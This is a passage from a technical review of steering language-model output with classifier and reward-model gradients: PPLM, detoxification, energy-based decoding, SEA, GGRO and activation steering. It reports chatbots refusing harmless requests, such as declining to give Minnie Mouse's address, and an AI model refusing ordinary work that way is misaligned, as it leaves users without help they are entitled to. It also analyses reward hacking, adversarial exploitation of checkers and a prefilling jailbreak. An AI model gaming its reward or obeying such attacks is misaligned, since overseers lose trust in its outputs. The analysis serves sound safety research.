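Dathathri and colleagues warn that, without restraints, this procedure quickly produces "adversarial or fooling examples", and they cite the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues. They added two restraints. One is a penalty on the KL divergence between the steered and original next-word probabilities, with a weight of only 0.01. The other is the combination in the fourth step, which draws the next word from a distribution proportional to

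p̃^0.9 · p^0.1

where p̃ is the steered probability and p the original. Exponents on p̃ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well.

This second restraint is weak. Suppose the original model gives one word a 50% chance and another a one-in-a-million chance, and the steered model gives each 50%. Combining the two models' probabilities still leaves the second word with a 21% chance.

The step size therefore matters a lot. With the prompt "The potato" and the science list, a step size of 0.01 gave a readable passage about the health risks of potatoes. At 0.1, GPT-2 soon just repeated the word "experiment". Such repetition scores well because the score is highest when the next word is certain to come from the list. In another example, stopping the gradient steps after 20 words prevented the collapse.

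A less obvious failure came from the prompt "The pizza" and a list of words about outer space. GPT-2 described a restaurant with "additional space spaces, including space for an outdoor space space". The passage is still about seating, so its higher score is entirely due to adversarial exploitation.

### Ranking, gradients and both

To test selection, Dathathri and colleagues generated ten drafts, discarded very repetitive ones and kept the highest-scoring draft, or the top three in the topic experiments. People then compared passages in pairs, marked which, if any, had the intended topic or sentiment, and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

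| Method | Topic match | Fluency, topics | Sentiment match | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

(The paper's text swaps the first two topic figures. Its breakdown by topic also contains two gradient figures that are far too low to fit the 46.9% average and are probably misprints.)

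Ranking and gradients did about equally well on sentiment, but gradients reduced fluency much more. On topics, gradients did far better and reduced fluency only slightly. Coverage explains most of this pattern, which is easier to see when the sentiment results are split. Dathathri and colleagues also tested a classifier for "clickbait", the style of headlines written to attract clicks.

| Wanted attribute | Plain GPT-2 | Ranking | Gradient | Both |
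|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 3.7% | 28.1% | 41.5% | 74.8% |
| Negative sentiment | 34.8% | 54.8% | 37.8% | 72.6% |
| Clickbait | 36.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% | 60.7% |

Plain GPT-2 rarely wrote positive passages. If each draft has a 3.7% chance of being positive, ten drafts include a positive one only 31% of the time, so even a perfect ranking could not have done much better than the 28.1% achieved by the ranking actually used. With the gradient, a single draft was positive 41.5% of the time, so there were many more positive drafts to rank.

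Negative passages and clickbait were already common before steering, and the gradient alone barely changed how often they appeared. It raised the share of negative passages by three percentage points, while their fluency fell from 3.67 to 2.84, and it slightly lowered the share of clickbait.

Coverage doesn't fully explain the topic results. A perfect ranking that kept three of ten drafts could have reached about 36% at the average base rate, but the actual ranking reached 15.8%, so the word list was evidently a poor way to rank finished passages. Oddly, the gradient did little for negative sentiment by itself but raised the result of ranking from 54.8% to 72.6%. Perhaps steering produced some strongly negative drafts and some broken ones, and the ranking and the repetition filter removed the broken ones.

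Dathathri and colleagues applied that filter only when they ranked drafts, which also complicates the fluency comparison. Discarding repetitive text may have contributed as much as the classifier's ranking to the recovery from 2.79 to 3.29.

The automatic measure of fluency in "Plug and Play Language Models", perplexity, did not reflect the damage from steering. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token under a language model, so predictable text has a low perplexity. Under a separate language model, the sentiment passages had a perplexity of 42.1 without steering and 41.8 with gradient steering, although people gave the steered passages much lower marks.

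### Alternatives at the same cost

Dathathri and colleagues also tried changing the next-word probabilities directly, without gradients. For topics, they multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11, and people judged 35.7% of the passages to be on topic, compared with 47.8% for gradients with ranking. So for topics, simply boosting the listed words gives much of the benefit. For sentiment, they multiplied each candidate word's probability by the classifier's score for the text with that word added, and 18.9% of the passages matched the intended sentiment, no better than plain GPT-2.

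Changing the stored keys and values can also make words outside the list more likely, which multiplying the probabilities of listed words cannot do directly. In one passage steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws".

The comparison did not give ranking and gradients equal amounts of computation. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Plug and Play method took 1.40 seconds per token on a larger version of GPT-2, compared with 0.03 for plain generation. One steered draft therefore takes about as long as 47 plain ones. If each plain draft has a 3.7% chance of being positive, 47 drafts will include a positive one 83% of the time. This assumes that every prompt has the same chance, and a real ranking would often miss the positive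 draft. Still, the advantage of gradients for rare outputs would probably shrink if both methods had the same computing time.

### Detoxification

Removing toxic language is closer to what a norm checker is for. Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer toxicity classifier and followed its gradient away from toxicity, without ranking the outputs. They first prompted GPT-2 with strings that other researchers had designed to make it produce racist text. Volunteers judged 63.6% of the continuations toxic without steering and 4.6% with it. For three ordinary prompts, each naming an ethnic or religious group, the toxic share went from 10% to 6%, from 12% to 4%, and from 8% to 10%. Steering greatly reduced toxicity when most continuations were toxic, but its effect was unclear when few were.

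Welbl and colleagues ran a much larger test at DeepMind with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often at least one scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective API. Their filter sampled up to four drafts for each continuation and scored them with a separate classifier. It returned the first draft that scored below 0.01 for toxicity, or the least toxic of the four if none did.

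| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Filtering | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Gradient steering | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The measure is strict, because one bad continuation in 25 counts as a failure. If all toxic prompts were equally likely to produce toxic continuations, a score of 0.87 would mean that about 8% of the plain model's continuations were toxic. Gradient steering would lower this to about 5.5%, filtering to 1.5% and the combination to 1%. Filtering should do well here because most continuations were acceptable to begin with.

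However, a better classifier could account for much of filtering's large lead, so the results don't fairly compare selection with gradients. The filter used BERT, a full language model that Welbl and colleagues fine-tuned on about as much data as they could get from one public set of online comments. The steering used a single linear layer on the generator's own representations, trained on a different set of comments.

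Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, used one classifier both to steer GPT-2 with the classifier's gradient and, separately, to filter its output by picking the least toxic of ten drafts. People found the output of both methods less toxic than plain GPT-2's, but Xu and colleagues say that filtering performed poorly because GPT-2 rarely gave non-toxic continuations of toxic prompts, which is the coverage problem again. With a weaker classifier and a generator that kept producing toxic drafts, filtering lost the advantage it had in Welbl and colleagues' test.

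### False alarms and text quality

Perspective API's scores could have fallen without the text becoming less toxic, so Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate 300 continuations for each method. The average human toxicity ratings fell too, and the methods ranked in mostly the same order as they did by Perspective API score.

After strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be not toxic. One of these described a Belgian-style beer and scored 0.90. Welbl and colleagues trained another variant on only the least toxic documents in the training data. Among its continuations with scores above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the plain model. One of the researchers checked 50 of the flagged texts and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

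Some of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose a classifier catches all toxic texts and wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000. If 5,000 of 100,000 texts are toxic, it flags those and 95 harmless ones, so 98% of its alarms are correct. If detoxification leaves only 50 toxic texts, it flags those and 100 harmless ones, so only a third of its alarms are correct. These false alarms make a method look worse than it is, whereas adversarial exploitation makes it look better. In either case, lowering the score further may no longer reduce toxicity.

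Gradient steering did not seem to make Perspective API less informative. The correlation between its scores and human ratings was 0.49 for the plain model, 0.59 with gradient steering and 0.35 with filtering. Neither method used Perspective API, so these figures show little about how far steering exploited the classifier it used.

Text quality also differed little. People rated 98% of both the plain and the steered continuations grammatical and comprehensible, and found the steered ones slightly more consistent with the prompt. But Welbl and colleagues had already removed very repetitive steered texts, so the ratings exclude the method's most obvious failures.

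### Dialects and identity groups

Toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to African-American English and to texts that mention minority groups. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective API scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% in White-aligned English. Steering a generator away from high scores may therefore also steer it away from the dialect.

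Welbl and colleagues found that removing documents with high toxicity scores from the training data made models worse at predicting all kinds of text. The loss was larger for African-American English than for White-aligned English, for sentences about actresses than for those about actors, and for sentences about Hispanic Americans than for those about European Americans. Welbl and colleagues did not measure these losses for gradient steering.

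Xu and colleagues found that steering GPT-2 with the classifier's gradient multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. These factors correspond to increases in the loss per token of 0.74 and 1.46. Using a different model and classifier, Welbl and colleagues estimated that picking the best of four drafts raised the loss by at most 0.13 on any of the gender and ethnic groups they tested. However, the increase in loss can be small even when a filter removes a topic almost entirely.

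Human ratings suggest that selecting outputs with the classifier does not avoid the problem. When Xu and colleagues used prompts in African-American English, the quality of the continuations dropped for every detoxification method, including filtering, and the models tended to change the subject. The researchers blame the labels in the classifier's training data, which affect the output whether the operator uses the classifier's scores or its gradient.

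### A claim of lower toxicity and better fluency

UDDIA, a method from Yang and colleagues, is the best evidence that a classifier's gradient need not damage the text. It uses the Plug and Play toxicity classifier but changes fewer numbers. It takes one gradient step per token and adjusts only the bias terms, which are constants that a neural network adds within each layer.

On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52.0% for plain GPT-2 to 18.9%. Perplexity also improved, from 25.45 to 22.64. Yang and colleagues suggest that the classifier's gradient may make text more natural as well as less toxic.

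UDDIA's experiments suggest a different explanation for its better fluency score. UDDIA first adjusts the upper 18 of GPT-2's 36 layers. If the passage has a perplexity above 30, it tries again with 15 layers, then 12, and so on. It makes up to six attempts and returns the first passage within the limit, or the one with the lowest perplexity if none is. In a smaller test without these repeats, toxicity hardly changed (4.0% instead of 4.3%), but perplexity rose from 22.40 to 47.08. The better fluency score therefore comes from steering difficult passages less and selecting by perplexity, while plain GPT-2 had only one attempt. Combining the two methods is still useful, since the gradient reduces toxicity and selection protects fluency.

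Yang and colleagues also measured how well the adjusted model predicted existing Wikipedia text, a test with no drafts to choose from. Its perplexity rose from 22.79 to 1,580, so the adjustment changed the model's probabilities far more than a reader would guess from the selected passages.

The size of the toxicity reduction is also uncertain, because Yang and colleagues took plain GPT-2's scores from an earlier paper and Perspective API changes over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that such changes altered UDDIA's results soon after publication, and urges caution in comparing scores between papers. The reduction looks real, since human raters put toxicity at 1.20 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.66 for plain GPT-2. They found UDDIA's text slightly less fluent, rating it 3.77 compared with 3.86 for plain GPT-2.

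## Energy-based decoding: gradients applied to words

Plug and Play Language Models steer a reply one word at a time, while energy-based decoding revises all the words together. Applying gradients to words is difficult because words are discrete, so there is no word a hundredth of the way from "wrong" to "incorrect" for a gradient step to reach.

To apply gradients to words, researchers replace each word with numbers that can vary smoothly, which produces a relaxed text. Some methods use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model looks up for the words it reads. Others use logits, one number for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The models then receive an average of all the words' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities.

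Real words are isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Neither the checker nor the language model was trained on anything between these points, so a relaxed text is outside the training data of both.

### Energy and the Langevin update

The energy of a text y is a single number that is low when the text is both probable and compliant:

E(y) = −log p(y) + λ·c(y)

Here c(y) is the checker's penalty, which is higher for worse compliance, and p and λ are defined as before. Some methods also weight the first term. If the penalty is minus the checker's score r(y), then exp(−E(y)) equals p(y)·exp(λ·r(y)), the tilted distribution before dividing by Z.

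To sample from this distribution, most energy-based methods use Langevin dynamics, which repeats the update

y ← y − η·∇E(y) + √(2η)·z

where η is the step size and z is a fresh list of random numbers from a bell curve with variance 1. The gradient term moves the relaxed text towards lower energy, and the noise keeps it from settling at the nearest low point. With small enough steps and a long enough run, the points it visits follow a distribution proportional to exp(−E).

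In practice the runs are much too short for that, often between 20 and 250 steps, so the procedure is closer to noisy optimisation than to sampling. The mathematical guarantee also covers only the relaxed text, which the operator still has to turn back into words.

### How a good score rounds to a bad word

Suppose the chatbot's reply ends "The account number is ___" and the vocabulary has only two words. Each has an embedding of two numbers: "incorrect" is (3, 0) and "idiotic" is (0, 1). The checker scores an embedding (a, b) as

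r = 1 − 0.02·a² − 0.8·b².

The checker gives "incorrect" 0.82 and "idiotic" 0.20, so it ranks the two words correctly. But its highest score is at (0, 0), which isn't a word. The gradient at "incorrect" is (−0.12, 0), so following it lowers the first number and doesn't change the second.

| Relaxed word | Its score | Nearest real word | Real word's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.82 | incorrect | 0.82 |
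| (2, 0) | 0.92 | incorrect | 0.82 |
| (1, 0) | 0.98 | idiotic | 0.20 |
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | idiotic | 0.20 |

The score rises at every step, and the customer receives an insult. No test on real text would have revealed a problem with this checker. For simplicity, the example leaves out the language model's term. That term could pull the search back towards "incorrect", but only if the language model's probabilities are sensible between words.

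### COLD, MuCoLa and BOLT

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) was the first to apply Langevin dynamics to text in this way. COLD adjusts the logits at every position of a passage. Its energy includes a fluency term, which penalises any mismatch between the relaxed word at a position and the language model's prediction for it. Other terms in the energy compete with fluency, so taking the word with the highest adjusted logit at each position could still give disfluent text. The final step therefore considers only the k words that the language model rates most likely at that position, and picks the one with the highest adjusted logit.

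One of COLD's tests shows the appeal of revising a whole passage at once. The task was to write the missing middle of a story, given its beginning and end. Human raters gave COLD 3.06 for fitting the ending, compared with 2.68 for a model that wrote from left to right without seeing the ending. COLD scored slightly lower on grammar, at 4.44 compared with 4.57.

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduces MuCoLa, which adjusts embeddings instead of logits. After every step, it replaces each adjusted embedding with that of the nearest real word, an operation called projection. In preliminary experiments without projection, most of the low-energy solutions were "garbled text". This is the most direct evidence in this line of work that following the gradient through relaxed text leads to adversarial exploitation.

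Projection helps because each new gradient is computed at real words. In the toy example, a step that lands near "idiotic" is moved to the word itself and scores 0.20 instead of 0.98, so the search may recover. But projection also undoes any step too short to reach another word.

MuCoLa also limits the checker's influence on the text. The operator sets a threshold, such as a toxicity probability below 0.01. The weight on the checker's term grows while the text violates the threshold and shrinks towards zero once the text meets it, which leaves only the language model's term. In the toxicity test that Yang and colleagues also used for UDDIA, MuCoLa lowered the chance of a toxic continuation from 52.0% to 8.8%, while perplexity rose only from 25.45 to 29.92. But MuCoLa was 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary generation, and its 50-word passages often ended in repetition.

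*BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) goes back to letting the language model write the text from left to right, with an adjustable bias added to the logits at each position. After each complete draft, BOLT uses the gradient of the energy to update the biases, and the model writes another draft. The gradient has to pass through the choice of each word, which is not a smooth function. BOLT therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which gives the models the words actually chosen but treats the choice as smooth in the backward pass. This means the checker always scores real text, and only the gradient is approximate.

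BOLT was about 17 times as fast as MuCoLa, and human judges rated its text the most fluent of three methods in 74.4% of comparisons. The third method, Mix&Match, proposes random changes to sentences and accepts or rejects them based on the energy, without using gradients. The table gives the share of passages with the intended sentiment according to the classifier used for steering, a separate classifier, and people.

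| Method | Uses gradients | Steering classifier | Separate classifier | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | Yes | 93.2% | 86.6% | 65.0% |
| BOLT | Yes | 95.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% |
| Mix&Match | No | 96.1% | 85.0% | 33.9% |

Mix&Match, which does not use gradients, has the largest gap between the classifiers' ratings and people's. It can drift far from ordinary text because each round starts from the previous one, as in the evolutionary search that produced fooling images. One of its passages reads "The chicken was exceptional. also on display were judge chambers, master of". Some of the gap may arise because people could find no clear sentiment in text like this, but a useful checker should not have scored it so confidently either.

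The toxicity results also suggest some caution about automatic scores. On the measure based on Perspective API, toxicity was less than half as common with BOLT as with COLD (0.111 versus 0.239). Yet people labelled similar shares of the passages toxic, 15.5% for BOLT and 16.9% for COLD.

### Discrete biasing: the gradient nominates words

In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, Pynadath and Zhang (2025) argue that the trouble comes from moving in small steps through a continuous space when the output is discrete. They found that BOLT changed fewer and fewer words as it ran, while its text became less fluent. Their method, discrete biasing, uses the gradient only to propose whole words.

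It represents each word of a draft as a list with a 1 for that word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. The gradient of the checker's score with respect to these lists has an entry g_ij for each position i and word j, which estimates how the score would change if word j counted slightly more at position i. The procedure is as follows:

1. The language model writes a draft, always choosing its most probable next word.
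2. The operator computes the gradient of the checker's score for this draft.
3. At each position, the operator draws a "bias word" from the 250 words that the language model considers most likely there. A word other than the current one has a weight of exp(g_ij/τ), and the current word has a weight of 1.
4. The language model writes a new draft. At each position, every candidate word loses some of its logit, in proportion to the squared distance between its embedding and the bias word's.
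5. After repeating this 20 times (200 for some tasks), the operator returns the draft with the highest checker score.

The temperature τ controls how closely the draw follows the gradient. Pynadath and Zhang set it to 0.1, so a word whose entry is 0.2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be drawn. If the bias word fits the sentence badly, the language model can ignore it or write a word with a similar meaning.

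The third step is the weak point because it uses the slope at one word to predict the effect of a complete swap. In the toy example, the slope at "incorrect" predicts that switching to "idiotic" will raise the score by 0.36. The switch actually lowers it by 0.62. Discrete biasing could therefore propose "idiotic", but the checker would score the actual draft at 0.20 and the final selection would discard it. The final selection makes the gradient's mistakes about unfinished swaps matter much less, but it can't catch a real word that the checker itself scores too highly.

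With GPT-2 and a classifier for positive sentiment, discrete biasing reached an average probability of 0.992 on the steering classifier, compared with 0.903 for BOLT. The averages were 0.894 and 0.747 on a second classifier, trained on the same reviews but with different embeddings, and 0.975 and 0.878 on a third, trained on other data. Discrete biasing therefore also outperformed BOLT on both classifiers that were not used for steering. The drop on the second classifier suggests that both methods' scores depended partly on the steering classifier's particular weights, although classifiers can also differ in how readily they label a text positive. MuCoLa showed no such drop, scoring 0.841 on the steering classifier and 0.843 on the second, perhaps because it stops steering once it reaches a threshold.

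Discrete biasing lost little fluency, with a perplexity of 11.8 compared with 9.9 for BOLT and 34.8 for MuCoLa. It also produced more than twice as many words per second as BOLT, since its gradient doesn't pass through the language model. On the toxicity task, the most toxic continuation per prompt scored 0.211 on average, compared with 0.264 for BOLT, but Perspective API classed 6.8% of the text as toxic with both methods.

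The main experiments on MuCoLa, BOLT and discrete biasing compared them with other steering methods, but not with best-of-N sampling using the same classifier. The results show that gradients can steer GPT-2 without ruining its prose, but they don't establish whether an operator needed gradients to do so.

### SEA: reward gradients for chatbots

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, did make that comparison. They applied energy-based decoding to Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with a general reward model in place of a narrow classifier. Their method, SEA (Simple Energy Adaptation), works like this:

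1. The base model writes a response, and the operator keeps its logits at every position.
2. The base model and the reward model both evaluate the response. A straight-through estimator supplies the gradient of the log-probability and the reward with respect to the logits.
3. The operator moves the logits in the direction that raises both, and adds noise.
4. After up to 100 or so repetitions, usually in four parallel runs, the operator converts the logits back into words, using the base model's most likely words as a guide.
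5. The base model rewrites the result to remove repetition and complete unfinished sentences.

The reported gains are large. The table shows the share of responses that a separate classifier judged harmful when the model was given the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts.

| Base model | Plain | Best-of-64 | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 66.0% | 43.9% | 5.6% |
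| Llama, 3 billion | 50.8% | 28.3% | 6.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 14.4% | 8.9% | 3.9% |

These versions of Llama had been trained to follow instructions but had no safety training. The weakest model gained the most, as expected from the coverage argument. On the largest model, SEA took about 9 seconds per response, compared with 7 for best-of-64. A shorter version took 6 seconds and was nearly as safe. With a weaker reward model, the harmful share for the smallest Llama rose only to 10.6%.

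Yuan and colleagues also tested for reward hacking. They had other language models judge the responses, and GPT-4o gave SEA a win rate of 90%, compared with 73% for best-of-64 and 75% for best-of-256. They report that SEA's KL divergence from the base model was 3.91, about the same as best-of-128's. However, all their best-of-N figures match the standard formula, which gives only an upper bound on the divergence, so they are not quite comparable with SEA's figure.

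The reward model's gradient accounts for less of the improvement than the headline results suggest. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reward model from the energy in a single-run test on the 1-billion-parameter model, the harmful share still fell from 66.0% to 31.2%. Adding the reward model lowered it further to 13.7%, so about two thirds of the total reduction did not depend on the checker's gradient. They attribute that part to the noise, which lets the search explore more responses. The final rewriting step could also be responsible, since it gives the base model a second chance to write something harmless, and best-of-N had no such step.

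The best-of-N results also look too weak in places. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best of eight answers had an average reward of 4.84, while a single plain answer had 6.19. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers can't lower the average reward if all the answers come from the same distribution, so the candidates probably came from a less favourable sampling setting than the plain answers. This would also help explain why best-of-64 solved only 16% of these problems, compared with 27.5% for the plain model and 32% for SEA.

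SEA's text could be clumsy even after rewriting. One example response in the paper describes the Higgs boson as "the fundamental particle predicted but the Standard Model".

### GGRO: a few steered words

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, use reward gradients much more sparingly. Their method, GGRO, lets the base model write normally and intervenes only where the model is unsure what comes next. It measures this with the entropy of the next-word distribution,

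H = −Σ p_j·log p_j,

where p_j is the probability of word j. For the safety tests, GGRO intervenes when H exceeds 1.5, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 4.5 equally likely words. These points divide the response into segments, and GGRO handles each segment in turn:

1. The base model writes the segment, always choosing its most probable next word, until it reaches another uncertain point.
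2. The reward model scores the segment, and a backward pass gives the slope g_j of the reward with respect to each possible word j at the start of the segment.
3. GGRO puts the word with the highest g_j at the start. Lin and Zhang call this a nudging token.
4. The base model rewrites the rest of the segment from that word.
5. After up to eight versions, GGRO keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on.

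The paper's Equation 4 has the opposite sign in the third step. It gives each word a weight of exp(−g_j), which would select the word expected to lower the reward most. The formula for discrete biasing, which GGRO adapts, is for a quantity that should be high, whereas Lin and Zhang insert an energy equal to minus the reward. Their description makes clear that they want words that raise the reward. The experiments probably used the right sign, because GGRO's segments scored higher on average than segments sampled from the base model. (SEA's printed update contains a similar slip: it subtracts the gradient of a quantity that it is supposed to increase.)

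Lin and Zhang tested GGRO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model of the same size. To make the safety test difficult, they used a prefilling attack, in which the chatbot's answer to a harmful request already begins "Sure, I can help with that." A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged whether the completed answer was harmful. Lin and Zhang also measured how often the chatbot refused harmless requests, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the helpfulness of its answers to 150 other prompts from 1 to 10. The last two columns give accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Pro is the harder set.

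| Method | Harmful completions | Benign refusals | Helpfulness | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 92.8% | 52.5% |
| SEA | 42.2% | 2.0% | 7.34 | 87.8% | 49.9% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 94.3% | 54.0% |

GGRO's clearest advantage is in safety. When an attacker prefills the opening of an answer with an agreement to help, the model rarely goes on to refuse, so a set of sampled drafts may not include a refusal. In Yuan and colleagues' example of such an attack, SEA raised the probability that the answer would continue with "However" from 0.00022 to 0.0026. At the lower probability, 64 ordinary drafts would have only a 1.4% chance of including at least one with "However" at that point. GGRO can insert such a word and let the model continue from there.

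The drawback is more refusals of harmless requests than with best-of-64, although fewer than with the plain model. Some of the extra refusals were silly, such as declining to give Minnie Mouse's home address for privacy reasons. Lin and Zhang consider the reduction in harm well worth these refusals, which seems reasonable for a chatbot under attack but less obviously so for one that mostly receives ordinary questions.

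GGRO and best-of-64 gave about equally helpful responses. In direct comparisons judged by Gemini, GGRO's response won 45.3% of the time and best-of-64's won 44.7%. GGRO was faster on long answers, taking 367 minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions, while best-of-64 took 1,293. It was somewhat slower on short answers.

SEA does much worse here than in its own paper. It beat the plain model on safety and reasoning but made the responses less helpful, and best-of-64 did better than SEA on every measure. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a weaker reward model, SEA lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 80.0% to 76.0% and on MMLU-Pro from 39.5% to 30.7%. Lin and Zhang blame the way SEA changes the logits everywhere, which often produces incoherent text that the base model then has to repair.

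The two papers used different base models and safety tests, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But each team found its own method best, and Zhang also helped invent discrete biasing. An independent comparison would be more convincing than either paper.

GGRO's advantage also shrank on the smaller model. It reduced harmful completions from 67.8% to 59.4%, compared with 65.9% for best-of-64 and 60.5% for CARDS, which accepts or rejects segments by reward without using gradients. GGRO matched best-of-64 on helpfulness and ARC-Challenge accuracy. A weaker reward model may give less useful gradients, but the base model changed too, so the cause is unclear.

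In a test on another model, Qwen3-8B, 25% of the plain model's responses were harmful, compared with 14% for best-of-64 and 11% for GGRO. The test had only 100 prompts, so GGRO produced just three fewer harmful responses than best-of-64.

### What the gradient contributes

GGRO combines a gradient with repeated selection, so its results alone don't show how much each contributes. Lin and Zhang therefore tested a version without the gradient, which sampled segments from the base model and kept the one with the highest reward. On the 8B model, the rate of harmful completions was 54.0% for the plain model, 38.0% with selection alone, and 26.0% with full GGRO, so selection accounts for 16 points of the reduction and the gradient for another 12.

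This is good evidence that the gradient helps when safe continuations are rare, although the two versions also differ in that GGRO always continues with the most probable word while the version without gradients samples. Other results also suggest that the gradient helps. When Lin and Zhang raised the entropy threshold, nudging tokens fell from 9.7% to 6.3% of the text and the harmful share rose from 26% to 38%, the same as without gradients.

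The gradient contributed little on reasoning tests. Removing it lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 93.0% on ARC-Challenge (100 questions) and from 54.0% to 52.9% on MMLU-Pro (210 questions), a difference of about two questions on each test.

GGRO did worse when it drew the nudging token at random, with probability proportional to exp(g_j), instead of always taking the top-ranked one. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell to 89.0% and the harmful share rose to 29.7%. Lin and Zhang found that random draws often introduced incoherent or improbable words, so much of the gradient's ranking below the top token was unusable.

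### Whether GGRO resists reward hacking

Lin and Zhang also claim that GGRO is less prone to reward hacking than best-of-N. They tested both methods on MMLU-Pro with increasing amounts of computing time, using 2 to 48 drafts for best-of-N and 1 to 8 versions of each segment for GGRO. Best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout, and its reward rose moderately and then levelled off.

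This result is less surprising because GGRO gives its gradient very little freedom to exploit the checker's errors faster than selection would. GGRO uses the gradient to insert only a few words, and the base model writes the rest. The reward model then rescores the resulting text, so a word favored only because of a misleading gradient can lose to another version of the segment.

Lin and Zhang attribute the result to weaker optimisation. GGRO compares fewer than ten candidates at a time, so they expect it to encounter fewer of the extreme scores where the reward model's errors dominate. This explanation is about how extensively the method searches, so it would apply equally to a method without gradients.

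The number of candidates is also a slightly misleading measure of this pressure, because it applies to each segment. If about a tenth of a 256-word answer is nudging tokens, the answer has about 25 segments, and the reward model may compare 200 versions in all. Small preferences can accumulate across segments, as in other kinds of stepwise selection. GGRO's reward stayed moderate, which is better evidence that the pressure is weak.

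A fair test would therefore compare accuracy at the same average reward, much as Singh and colleagues did with images, rather than at equal computing time. It would also include segment selection without gradients at every budget. Lin and Zhang report only one such result for MMLU-Pro, 52.9%. This is slightly above the 52.5% for best-of-64, so working in short segments may provide most of any protection GGRO offers.

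The GGRO experiment also never follows the gradient far enough to find where the method fails. MuCoLa's garbled text came from following the gradient freely through relaxed embeddings, whereas GGRO stops after eight versions of a segment, all made entirely of real words. *∇-Reasoner*, a newer method that adjusts logits using gradients from both the language model and a reward model, likewise adds rejection sampling to make the results more robust. An operator who wants to use reward gradients on text can reasonably copy these restraints, but their success is little evidence of what would happen if the gradient were followed further.

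## Steering a model's internal activations

Energy-based decoding changes the words of a reply, or the numbers the model uses to pick them. Activation steering acts earlier, on activations, the lists of numbers that pass between a language model's layers. Activations vary continuously, so a gradient step can change them directly, without rounding to the nearest word. But the later layers learned to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce, so the model may write poor text if steering produces unusual ones.

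Researchers call several methods "steering", and most of them don't differentiate through a checker. Much of the evidence about side effects comes from methods that don't, so it applies only indirectly to steering with a checker's gradients.

### Fixed vectors, precomputed gradients and live gradients

Let h be the activation at one layer for one token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The simplest procedure adds the same steering vector v to every activation:

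h′ = h + λ·v

Here v is the average activation over texts with the wanted trait minus the average over texts without it, and λ sets the strength of the steering. This method is called difference-in-means steering, or contrastive activation addition (CAA) when it uses matched pairs of texts. The operator computes v once, from perhaps a hundred pairs, and needs no gradient or checker.

GrAInS, a method from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, also adds a fixed vector but uses gradients to find it. For a prompt x with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, they define

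f(x) = log P(preferred | x) − log P(dispreferred | x).

The gradient of f shows which tokens of the prompt favour which answer. A single gradient can be close to zero when the model is already confident, so they add up gradients along a path from a blank token to the real one. They then blank out the three tokens that most favour the preferred answer and record how h changes, and do the same for the three that most favour the other answer. From 50 examples, they extract the main direction of each kind of change, and v is the difference between the two directions. During generation, the method computes

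h′ = (h + λ·v)·‖h‖ / ‖h + λ·v‖

where the fraction restores the activation's original length. The gradients pass through the generator's own probabilities, so this procedure doesn't differentiate a checker either.

The remaining procedure follows a checker's gradient while the model is writing:

h ← h + α·∇s(h)

Here s is the checker's score for the activation and α is the step size. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduced K-Steering, in which the checker is a probe with two hidden layers and s is its average logit (raw output) for the wanted traits minus its average for the unwanted ones. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents RE-Control, in which s is a value model's prediction, from an unfinished reply, of the finished reply's reward.

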